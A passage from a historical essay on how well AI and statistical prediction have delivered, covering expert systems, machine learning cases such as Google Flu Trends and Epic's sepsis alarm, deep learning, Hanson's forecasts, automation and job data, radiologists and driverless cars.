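Expert systems were brittle. A doctor who meets an unfamiliar case can fall back on general knowledge, but a rule-based program has only its rules and may give a confident, absurd answer. Doug Lenat gave the example of a medical program that might diagnose a rusty car with measles. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. His staff entered millions of facts and rules over the following decades, but Cyc did not reach the general understanding he had hoped for. This suggests that more time in the 1980s would not have solved the problem.

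Extracting the knowledge was also laborious. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, took 20 person-years to produce 475 rules, or about 24 per person per year. At that rate, DARPA's 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years, not counting updates. Better tools could speed up the typing, but experts often cannot explain how they reach a judgement, so it is hard to get rules by interviewing them.

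Lisp machines failed for another reason. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp about as well for much less money, so even customers who were happy with their expert systems had reason to stop buying Lisp machines.

The brittleness of expert systems and the expense of acquiring their knowledge were limits of the method. Even free hardware would not have reduced the number of XCON's rules that needed changing each year. Symbolics had a separate problem, since it lost its market to cheaper workstations, and a perfect way of extracting knowledge would not have prevented that. The bankruptcies therefore do not prove that expert systems did not work, although the two kinds of trouble arrived close together. Good performance did not guarantee adoption either. In a 1979 test, specialists approved of MYCIN's recommendations at least as often as those of Stanford's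 own doctors, but it never entered routine use, because hospitals had no convenient way to fit it into a doctor's day and nobody had settled who would answer for its errors.

### What survived, and the AI effect

Companies still use rules written by people. Insurers use them to check claims, banks to screen loan applications, and manufacturers to check that the parts of an order fit together. The rules usually come from a policy or a catalogue, so the company can look them up instead of having to get them from an expert. Vendors sell the software as business-rule management or product configuration, and they rarely mentioned AI after the name became an embarrassment. One of these vendors, the French company ILOG, bought Bixby's optimisation company CPLEX in 1997, and IBM bought ILOG in 2009.

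The US Department of Commerce estimated the world market for AI systems at $900 million in 1994. This is close to the 1985 figure of $1 billion, but that figure includes what companies spent on their own staff, so comparing the two does not establish whether use rose or fell. Frederick Hayes-Roth, a leading figure in the field, wrote in the early 1990s that such systems had "attained a permanent and secure role in industry". He added that they had no hope of producing general, human-like intelligence.

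Defenders of AI point to the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling something AI once it works reliably. Chess programs seemed intelligent until one beat the champion, and then people described them as fast calculators. If successes leave the category while failures stay in it, AI's record will look worse than it was. The history of expert systems supports this argument. In 2000, a count of products sold as expert systems would have missed most of the rule-based software in use, just as a count of operations research departments would have missed most of the linear programming.

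The AI effect does not explain every failure, though. A change of name cannot account for the missed deadlines of 1967, the money lost on Lisp machines or the vehicle confused by shadows. Nor can it account for the unkept promise of a general system, since nobody had built one under any name. Roland and Shiman reached a similarly mixed conclusion in 2002. They wrote that AI was by then used in cars, medical devices and consumer electronics but still could not do what Strategic Computing had promised.

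## Machine learning without deep networks, 1990 to the 2010s

The builder of an expert system had to get its rules from a specialist. In machine learning, a program instead uses records of past cases to find a formula that would have predicted their outcomes. Before deep learning, the main methods were regression, which adds up weighted measurements; support vector machines, which separate two groups by the widest possible margin; and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

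Much of this work took place outside AI. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, IBM's speech researchers, whose work the company did not call AI, began in the 1970s to replace linguists' rules with statistics on which words follow which. Their largest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 their system could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe took a whole night to process each sentence. Statistical methods had become mainstream in language research by about 1992, while attendance at AI conferences kept falling until about 1999.

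### What the method needs

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 finished loans, of which 900 ended in default. An analyst chooses features, which are facts the lender knew when the customer applied, such as income and past missed payments. She fits a model to 7,000 of the loans, uses it to predict the outcomes of the other 3,000, and counts the errors. She holds the 3,000 back because a flexible model can fit quirks of the loans it was trained on. She also needs a baseline for comparison. A model that approves everyone is right 91 percent of the time, so 92 percent accuracy would be only a small improvement.

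A model that predicts well on loans held back from its training data will do as well on new customers only if they resemble the old ones. An advertising campaign or a recession can change who applies and who repays. The recorded outcome must also be the one that matters to the lender. Banks often define default as three months of missed payments, but four might be a better cutoff in a different economy. And a lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only the applicants it accepted.

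### Credit, spam and films

Consumer credit comes close to meeting these conditions. A bank makes thousands of similar decisions, loses money when it is wrong, and can refit its model as loans end. The American firm Fair Isaac had sold scoring systems to lenders since the 1950s, and in 1989 it introduced a general credit score that most large American lenders came to use.

Spam filters worked well too. Suppose that half of a user's mail is spam, and that "refinance" appears in 4 percent of spam but 0.1 percent of wanted mail. A message with that word is 40 times as likely to be spam as not. If it also contains "meeting", which appears in 1 percent of spam and 5 percent of wanted mail, the filter divides the odds by five. That leaves odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 percent. This calculation treats the words as independent, which they are not, but the filters worked anyway. In 2002 the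 programmer Paul Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no wanted ones, though he had tested it only on his own mail. Spammers deliberately change their wording, so new spam soon stops resembling old spam, but users label new spam every day, and the filter can learn the new wording from those labels.

Machine learning had more mixed results in recommendation. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, released about 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software. The team that won in 2009 cut the typical error from 0.95 stars to 0.86. Netflix had already adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, but it never used the full winning system because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work. The company was also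 moving to online streaming, where it could see what people watched and cared less about their ratings.

### Hand's "illusion of progress"

The statistician Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that diminishing returns of this kind were normal. He compared the best published result on ten randomly chosen data sets with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with a weighted sum of the features. The linear method achieved at least 85 percent of the possible improvement over always guessing the commonest class. These are five of the ten, with the ratio of errors added in the last column:

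| Data set | Error, commonest class | Error, linear method | Error, best method | Linear share of the gain | Linear errors per error of the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segments | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Congressional votes | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

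One reason for diminishing returns is that features overlap. Hand worked through a case in which every feature has the same correlation *t* with the outcome and the same correlation *r* with every other feature. With *d* features, a linear model then explains this share of the outcome's variance:

*dt*² / (1 + (*d* − 1)*r*)

If *t* and *r* are both 0.5, the first feature explains 25 percent, the second adds 8 percentage points, and the third adds 4. Ten features explain 45 percent, and no number of features can explain more than 50 percent. Each new feature is as informative on its own as the first, but the earlier features already contain most of its information.

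The small gains from complex models may also disappear in use. Hand had records of 92,258 two-year personal loans that a British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear model and a decision tree to half of the first 5,000 customers and applied both to later ones. The tree did better at first, but its advantage began to fade around the 40,000th customer. A bank could not have used either model much before then, because it would have had to wait two years to learn how the first loans turned out.

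The journal printed replies. In one of them, *Comment*, Friedman (2006) agreed with most of the premises but not with the conclusion that progress was an illusion. He pointed out that the linear method made at least 45 percent more errors than the best method on more than half of the ten data sets. A program that makes twice as many errors reading postal codes misdirects twice as much mail, whatever share of the possible gain it has achieved. He thought boosting and support vector machines were major advances, especially in science and engineering. He answered the argument about changing populations by noting that modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the data, so an analyst who expects change can choose a simpler fit.

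Hand, in *Rejoinder*, accepted that there had been substantial advances and that the ratio of errors might be the right measure for postal codes. But he supposed that handwriting on envelopes changes little over time, unlike the behaviour of bank customers. The two men were mostly describing different problems. A better model is worth having when conditions are stable and each error matters, but the fine detail it captures may be out of date if customers change every year. Holte's commentary, *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* (2006), supported the case for simple rules. He had found in 1993 that rules using a single feature were typically only about 3 percentage points less accurate than a full decision tree. Robin Hanson repeated a stronger version of the argument in 2016, that most firms need only linear regression.

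### Big data and Google Flu Trends

From about 2008, enthusiasm moved from methods to data. Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired, wrote in 2008 that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and scientists could do without theories. McKinsey estimated in 2011 that big data could be worth $300 billion a year to American health care and raise retailers' operating margins by 60 percent.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was a favourite example. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, but one or two weeks late. Google's engineers searched 50 million common queries for ones that rose and fell with the CDC's figures, and used 45 of them to estimate current flu levels. For weeks they had not used to build the model, their estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

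Google's flu estimates missed the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised the model. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article by David Lazer and three colleagues, reports that in the winter of 2012–13 the revised model estimated more than double the CDC's figure for doctor visits for flu. Its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

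Lazer and his colleagues blamed two things. First, Google had only 1,152 data points to match against its 50 million queries, so some queries were bound to fit by chance. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, for example, which is also played in winter. Second, new searches no longer resembled the old ones, partly because Google kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches in 2011 and possible diagnoses in 2012, which probably led more people to search for flu treatments even if no more of them were ill.

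| Method | Average error, in percentage points of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Projection from earlier CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

A better model would have helped, since combining Google's search data with the CDC's older figures halved Google's error. Flu was predictable in the short run, and the searches contained information that the CDC figures lacked. Google erred by treating a large new source as a replacement for a small, reliable one. In a later exchange, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (*Twitter*, 2014) stressed that these problems were not inherent to big data. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

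In 2016 McKinsey reviewed its own forecasts for big data and judged that American health care had captured only 10 to 20 percent of the value McKinsey had described, and retailers 30 to 40 percent. Around then, in an essay for EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the consultant Christian Madsbjerg complained that Amazon still recommended products he had just bought. Madsbjerg sold competing advice based on the human sciences, but national productivity figures showed no big-data boom either. Investors in the period's software firms did badly. Cloudera and Hortonworks, two of the best-known sellers of tools for storing very large data sets, merged in 2019 after their shares had disappointed. Companies kept collecting and analysing data, and the phrase "big data" gradually gave way to "data science" and then "AI".

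### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, offered its customers a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model was a form of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Epic had fitted it to about 405,000 patient stays. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it although nobody outside the company had published a large test of it.

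In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Only 183 of the flagged stays involved sepsis that doctors had not already treated promptly.

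Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert level would trade missed cases against false alarms, but it would not change how well the model ranks patients. On that measure, Wong's team found that the model scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Epic had claimed 76 to 83 percent in its own documents.

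More data of the same kind would probably have helped little, because 405,000 stays is already plenty for a regression. A bigger problem was that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis partly by what doctors did about it, so the model could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 2022 the company changed the definition and advised hospitals to refit the model to their own patients. There is some evidence that a better system can help. In a study of five hospitals that used an alarm from Johns Hopkins University, patients died less often when a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours than when confirmation took longer. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, though, and prompt confirmation may have coincided with better care in general.

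### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The most thorough test of how well people's lives can be predicted used a survey that follows thousands of American children born around 2000. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. The 160 teams that entered could use any method to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, and the family's material hardship, eviction, layoffs and job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted the rest.

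The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for a model that always guesses the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is about 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3 percent smaller. A regression with four variables came close to the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or a similar measure, when the child was nine.

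R² tends to be low for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6 percent of the families in the training data had been evicted, while 21 percent had experienced a layoff, which makes the scores hard to compare. But rarity does not explain the poor results for grades. A lack of skill does not explain them either, since the teams used very different methods and their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

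To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divided the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for such people. A better method or more families can reduce only the learning error. Asking more questions can reduce the irreducible error, but it gives the model more to learn from the same number of families. A model with a weight for each of just 1,000 features and each pair of them has 500,500 weights to estimate, and the researchers had 2,121 families to learn from.

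The interviews suggested that much of the error was irreducible. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy the researchers call Charles, and he got 1.75. He had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother moved him upstairs. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. Surveys could have recorded other things, such as the elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school each morning, but nobody had asked about them. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions.

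The six outcomes might have been unlucky choices, so in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median advantage over a regression with a single feature was 0.01. A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The R² for height at 15 was 0.62, but a model that used only the child's sex and height at nine did about as well. Cantrell and colleagues also describe a case where data from a small survey gave better predictions of births and adoptions than a large government register, mainly because the survey recorded whether people intended to have children.

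### Decisions about individuals

Courts, employers and welfare agencies had meanwhile begun to use such predictions. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that an organisation should not base decisions about individuals on predictions of their future unless it can answer seven objections. Several restate the conditions a model needs, since the people it judges may differ from those in the training data, and the recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the real one, as an arrest is for a crime. They add that life outcomes are hard to predict, that a model may perform worse for some groups, that people may change their behaviour to suit the formula, and that proper appeals would use up much of the money saved. They also argue that even an accurate prediction may not show what to do. If a defendant is likely to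 miss a court date, for example, the court must still decide whether to jail him or send him a reminder.

An advocate of prediction can reply that somebody has to decide, and that a judge who sets bail is also predicting. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* cites at least seventy years of evidence that simple statistical models predict outcomes such as recidivism and success in a PhD as well as people do. In a 2018 study of bail cited by Lundberg and colleagues, Jon Kleinberg and others estimated that a model could cut the number of people in jail before trial by 40 percent without increasing crime, and also reduce racial disparities.

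This is a strong reply to anyone who compares a model with perfect foresight. But the bail figure is an estimate from past records, which can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, just as a lender's records can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The estimate also assumes that judges would follow the model. When Kentucky required its judges to consult a risk score, Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. The reply also doesn't answer the objection about reminders, because a court that texts everyone doesn't need to predict who will forget. Whether to use a model therefore depends on both its accuracy and the alternatives.

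### Why there was no winter

The failures of Google Flu and the sepsis alarm did not lead to a general retreat from machine learning. Borges and Cajueiro (2023), in *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning*, collected 168,757 publications from 25 journals and conferences between 1986 and 2023 and found roughly exponential growth. The count exaggerates the growth because they chose venues that are prominent now, some of which began only in the 2010s. Even so, it shows no slump like the one in AI conferences after 1986. The failures occurred in unrelated organisations, and most users had bought a cheap method for a particular task, so a bank whose marketing model disappointed, for example, had no reason to give up credit scoring.

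Deep learning overtook the older methods on images, sound and text, but they remained competitive on tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each feature, as in a bank's loan records. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared the two approaches on 45 tabular data sets, mostly of about 10,000 rows, and found that combinations of decision trees outperformed deep networks and needed far less computation.

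That lead has since narrowed. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that TabPFN, a deep network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. In classification tasks, it did better in under three seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. TabPFN's inventors ran these tests themselves, and Friedman had warned readers to be suspicious of such tests. But *TabArena*, a public benchmark of 51 data sets that Nick Erickson and colleagues launched the same year, gave similar results. Pretrained networks did best on the smaller tables, and other deep networks had caught up with boosted trees when given enough computing time, though boosted trees remained strong. Combining several kinds of model gave the best results overall.

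The methods people use change more slowly than benchmark rankings. Cantrell and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the older methods were still widely used, and that the newer ones were not yet common for predictions about individuals. They had not tried TabPFN on their 484 outcomes and called its likely performance an open question. It might well reduce the learning error, but it could not have accounted for information missing from the data, such as Charles's basement.

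## Deep learning before chatbots, 2012 to 2022

An analyst who fits a regression to loan records chooses the features herself. This approach worked poorly on photographs, because nobody could write down the measurements that distinguish a leopard from a jaguar. A deep network learns its own features. It passes the image through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training uses a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how much each weight contributed to the errors, then adjusts the weights slightly. After many rounds, the early layers typically respond to edges and the later ones to parts of objects.

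### The ImageNet contest of 2012

Entrants in the annual ImageNet contest wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph and failed only if all five were wrong. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) reports that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, when the lowest error rate was 25.8 percent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered one, now known as AlexNet, and won with an error rate of 16.4 percent, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

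The result surprised the field because most computer-vision researchers had given up on neural networks, and the main ideas behind AlexNet dated from the 1980s. Since then, researchers had gained much more data and computing power. An older image contest had used 20 categories and about 20,000 pictures, while ImageNet's had well over a million pictures. When the ImageNet database first appeared, sceptics had asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object before managing one. AlexNet had 60 million weights, and its inventors trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

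In the 16 months before their ImageNet win, deep networks had won four smaller vision contests, with much less effect on the field. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet led researchers to compare methods mainly where data and computing power were plentiful, which is where deep networks do best. Other methods were often better on small data sets or at reasoning about causes. The contest therefore did not prove that deep learning would succeed elsewhere, but over the next ten years it did, in speech recognition, translation, the game of Go and predicting protein shapes. All of these had abundant data, a clear measure of success, or both.

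### Hanson's forecast of a bust

In his 2016 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that deep learning could predict more accurately, but doubted that this would be worth much to the economy. He compared it to an improvement in pipes. An invention that makes every kind of pipe cheaper may save a huge amount, but one that helps only with the largest pipes makes for dramatic demonstrations and saves less, because most of the value of pipes is in small ones.

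Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on pipes, $90 million on small ones and $10 million on large ones. An invention that makes all pipes 20 percent cheaper saves $20 million, while an invention that halves the cost of large pipes saves $5 million. If the second invention impresses engineers so much that they also use it for two-thirds of the small pipes, where it costs 10 percent more than the old kind, they add $6 million and the country spends $1 million more than before.

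Hanson thought most of the value of prediction also came from simple methods on small data sets. He got his claim that most firms need only linear regression from a computer scientist he considered good, who meant regression on cleaned-up data. Firms' usual obstacles were untidy data, departments that would not share it, and decisions that a better prediction would hardly improve. He reasoned that firms normally adopt new methods too early about as often as too late, but that during a fashion managers press their subordinates to use the new method, so most of the mistakes are early adoptions. He did not claim to know whether the losses would exceed the gains from a few big successes.

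He also described what he would expect to see if deep learning were about to transform the economy:

- Firms would be earning large new revenues from it in a very wide range of applications, with a striking rate of success.
- Share prices in the area would be rising far more than they had.
- Machines would displace most drivers and, in the same period, the workers in about ten other jobs as large as driving.

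By 2022 the first of these had not clearly happened, though language models have since brought in billions. The second had happened at least at Nvidia, whose shares rose more than fivefold between the end of 2016 and the end of 2022. Its annual data-centre revenue grew from $830 million to $15 billion over roughly the same period, partly through an acquisition. So the bust Hanson forecast had not arrived six years later, at least in spending on chips.

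The third sign is hard to meet because few occupations are anywhere near as large as driving. A broad count of American truck and delivery drivers comes to about three million, so eleven occupations of that size would total 33 million jobs, or a fifth of all American jobs in 2019. The average occupation has about 206,000 jobs, and machines could eliminate a hundred average occupations without producing ten losses the size of driving. No losses on either scale have happened so far. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, a London economist, saw no big drop in jobs even among translators, customer-service agents or programmers.

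Hanson's evidence about firms came mostly from what practitioners had told him, but it agrees with Hand's results for bank loans and with the poor predictions of children's lives. The comparison with pipes is weak in treating each problem as separate. Someone can train a network once on a very large data set and then adapt it to a small problem with a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Researchers were already doing this with ImageNet networks in 2016, and TabPFN and language models are based on the same idea. A firm with a small problem can therefore share the cost of the large network with everyone else who uses it.

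### A model of job thresholds

A few years before that post, in *This Time Isn't Different*, Hanson had explained why fast progress in machines might displace workers slowly. Each job has a threshold of ability that a machine must reach to take it over. If these thresholds are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), steady exponential progress removes only a small share of jobs in any decade.

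He gave no figures, but if machine ability doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. If the thresholds cover 20 orders of magnitude, machines pass 7.5 percent of them each decade and take over that share of jobs. If the thresholds cover only 2 orders, machines take over every job in about 13 years.

| Orders of magnitude covered by the thresholds | Jobs lost per decade, doubling every 2 years | Years to pass all jobs, doubling every 2 years | Years to pass all jobs, doubling every 6 months |
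|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% in the first decade | 13 | 3 |
| 5 | 30% | 33 | 8 |
| 10 | 15% | 66 | 17 |
| 20 | 7.5% | 133 | 33 |

Nobody has measured the spread of the thresholds, and it is not clear what unit anyone would use, because a chess program's strength, a robot's grip and a translator's accuracy have no common scale. In the model, displacement can be slow even when progress is fast, so mass unemployment cannot be inferred from the price of computing alone, but the model cannot show that displacement will stay slow.

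The assumption that the thresholds are evenly spread matters as much as the width of their range. Suppose they cover 20 orders of magnitude, but half of all jobs lie in a band 2 orders wide in the middle. At the same rate of progress, machines would displace about 4 percent of jobs per decade for 60 years, then half of all jobs in the next 13. An economist writing in year 59 would see only slow, steady displacement in the record, with no sign of the coming acceleration.

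### Looking for an automation revolution

Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate of 47 percent became the standard figure for the opposite view. They used a statistical model with nine features, such as manual dexterity and persuasion, to extend their labels for 70 occupations to 702. The 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations that the model rated more than 70 percent likely to be automatable. It describes what machines might become able to do within two decades, by 2033, not how many people will lose their jobs. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and two colleagues analyzed the tasks that workers reported doing, instead of whole occupations, and put the American figure at 9 percent.

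In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), the study of American jobs that Hanson later described to the Future of Life Institute, Scholl and Hanson looked for early signs of such a change. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 American job types were between 1999 and 2019, along with 251 other features of each job, all from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15 percent of the variation in how automated jobs were. The best 25 O*NET features explained about 55 percent, and once Scholl and Hanson included them, the measures of vulnerability added little.

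The strongest predictor of automation was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which is more typical of a 1950s factory than of deep learning. Neither the best predictors nor average reported automation changed significantly over the period. Jobs did gain more of the features associated with automation, though, enough to predict a rise of about a third of a standard deviation.

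In *Automation*, a blog post about the paper, Hanson acknowledged that the experts' standards might have changed over time. Someone who called an office with word processors highly automated in 1999 might have called the same office barely automated in 2019, so automation could have increased greatly without changing the ratings. There were also fewer than two reports per job type on average, which is little evidence about changes within a single job.

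Data that end in 2019 miss the effect of language models and cannot rule out a slow start. American factories had electric motors for decades before their productivity surged, and a similar survey in 1909 would have found machines driven mostly by shafts and belts. Scholl and Hanson also concluded that workers have "little to fear" if a revolution does come, which goes beyond their data. They found that past increases in automation predicted no change in pay or employment, but a revolution would by definition be unlike those increases.

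A 2022 study in the Monthly Labor Review, the journal of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, checked claims about which jobs were vulnerable to robots and AI. It followed 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had named as examples, and separated those that earlier computing had probably affected too.

| Change in number of jobs | 1999–2009 | 2008–2018 | 2019–2029, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
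| All US occupations | +10.5% | +6.6% | +3.7% |
| 10 occupations little affected by earlier computing | +10.4% | +13.9% | +5.8% |
| 17 occupations affected by earlier computing | +7.1% | +2.7% | −1.8% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | −0.5% | +8.9% | +1.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +49.4% | +20.0% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −41.3% | −9.4% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −50.9% | −14.2% |

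The occupations that AI alone should have hurt most grew faster than average. Employment of programmers and telemarketers fell steeply, but the decline began before deep learning. The bureau also calculated that an occupation shrinking by 25 percent a decade would lose 44 percent of its jobs in 20 years, close to what people feared from Frey and Osborne's figure. Between 1999 and 2018, occupations with only 9 percent of American jobs shrank that fast.

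The projections deserve less weight than the record. In an earlier forecast, the bureau expected jobs in the 27 occupations together to grow by 7.8 percent from 2008 to 2018, and they grew by 7.5 percent. But it expected programmers' jobs to fall by 3 percent, and they fell by 41 percent. It expected jobs moving freight and stock to fall by 1 percent, and they grew by 28 percent. The total was nearly right because the errors cancelled out, and a new technology could easily push several of them in the same direction.

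### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. He distinguishes Hinton's prediction about deep learning from his advice to stop training radiologists.

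Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. The United States had about 37,500 radiologists in 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports an economist's estimate that the number had grown by about 10 percent in ten years. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. By one count, employers were advertising 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its number of radiologists by 55 percent after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Training takes five or six years, so hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have had no newly trained radiologists from about 2022, during a shortage.

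The prediction about reading images was more accurate. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and made 44 percent fewer readings. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds physicians' performance. That summary is generous because a program tested on one kind of scan may fail on another, and the Swedish trial tested radiologists and AI together.

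Better image-reading AI did not replace radiologists, partly because they also advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. If reading takes half of a radiologist's time and AI makes it twice as fast, she saves a quarter of her time. Hospitals would still need as many radiologists as before if the total amount of work grew by a third. Actual caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Another reason is that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

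In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports his view that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is fair for image analysis. But he had also made a forecast about radiologists' jobs when he compared working radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down.

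### Driverless cars

In 2016, Hanson named driving as a plausible exception to his argument, because it offered plenty of data and a large reward for accurate prediction. People in the industry promised much more than he did. He allowed "a few decades" for self-driving cars to displace most drivers, which he said would be within the normal historical rate of automation.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
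|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel by 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and people still drove nearly all its cars |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

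General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its driverless-car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo made the problem easier by choosing its cities, mapping them in detail, fitting its cars with costly sensors and employing staff who can advise the driving software remotely in confusing situations. Building a car that can drive anywhere a person can is much harder.

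If a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides replace the work of about 4,000 drivers. The industry's forecasts were therefore wrong by many years, while Hanson's "few decades" may still prove about right. People who concluded from the missed deadlines that the cars would never work were also wrong.

### Hanson since 2023

In *AI risk, again*, published a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson (2023) repeated his argument about booms. But he also expects a transition, most likely to an economy dominated by AI, some time in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

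He has also said that machines could plausibly take most jobs someday, perhaps quite suddenly, and proposed that workers insure themselves by buying assets that pay out only if this happens. He estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent annual risk of loss would cost about $300 a year. The proposal is consistent with his rough odds of one in five, since people can want insurance against an event they think is unlikely.

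On 5 May 2025, Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, his post on the published version of the 2019 study, saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had not changed the results much. The note contains no figures. The extra data would cover the first two years of widespread chatbot use, but O*NET updates only some of its occupations each year, so many of its ratings would still date from before ChatGPT.

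## The range and reliability of language models since 2022

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people could use the same software to draft a letter, explain a theorem or write a short program. By contrast, a program built to read breast scans can't do unrelated tasks such as driving a taxi. Some people conclude that language models differ in kind from earlier computing tools. If a single system suited most tasks, people would have few chances to overextend it by using it for tasks it didn't suit.

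Earlier researchers had promised generality too, but the General Problem Solver worked mainly on puzzles, and DARPA never got its general expert system. ChatGPT could do many different tasks at its release, though it did some badly. The value of this range depends on how much work users still have to do themselves.

### The work before and after an answer

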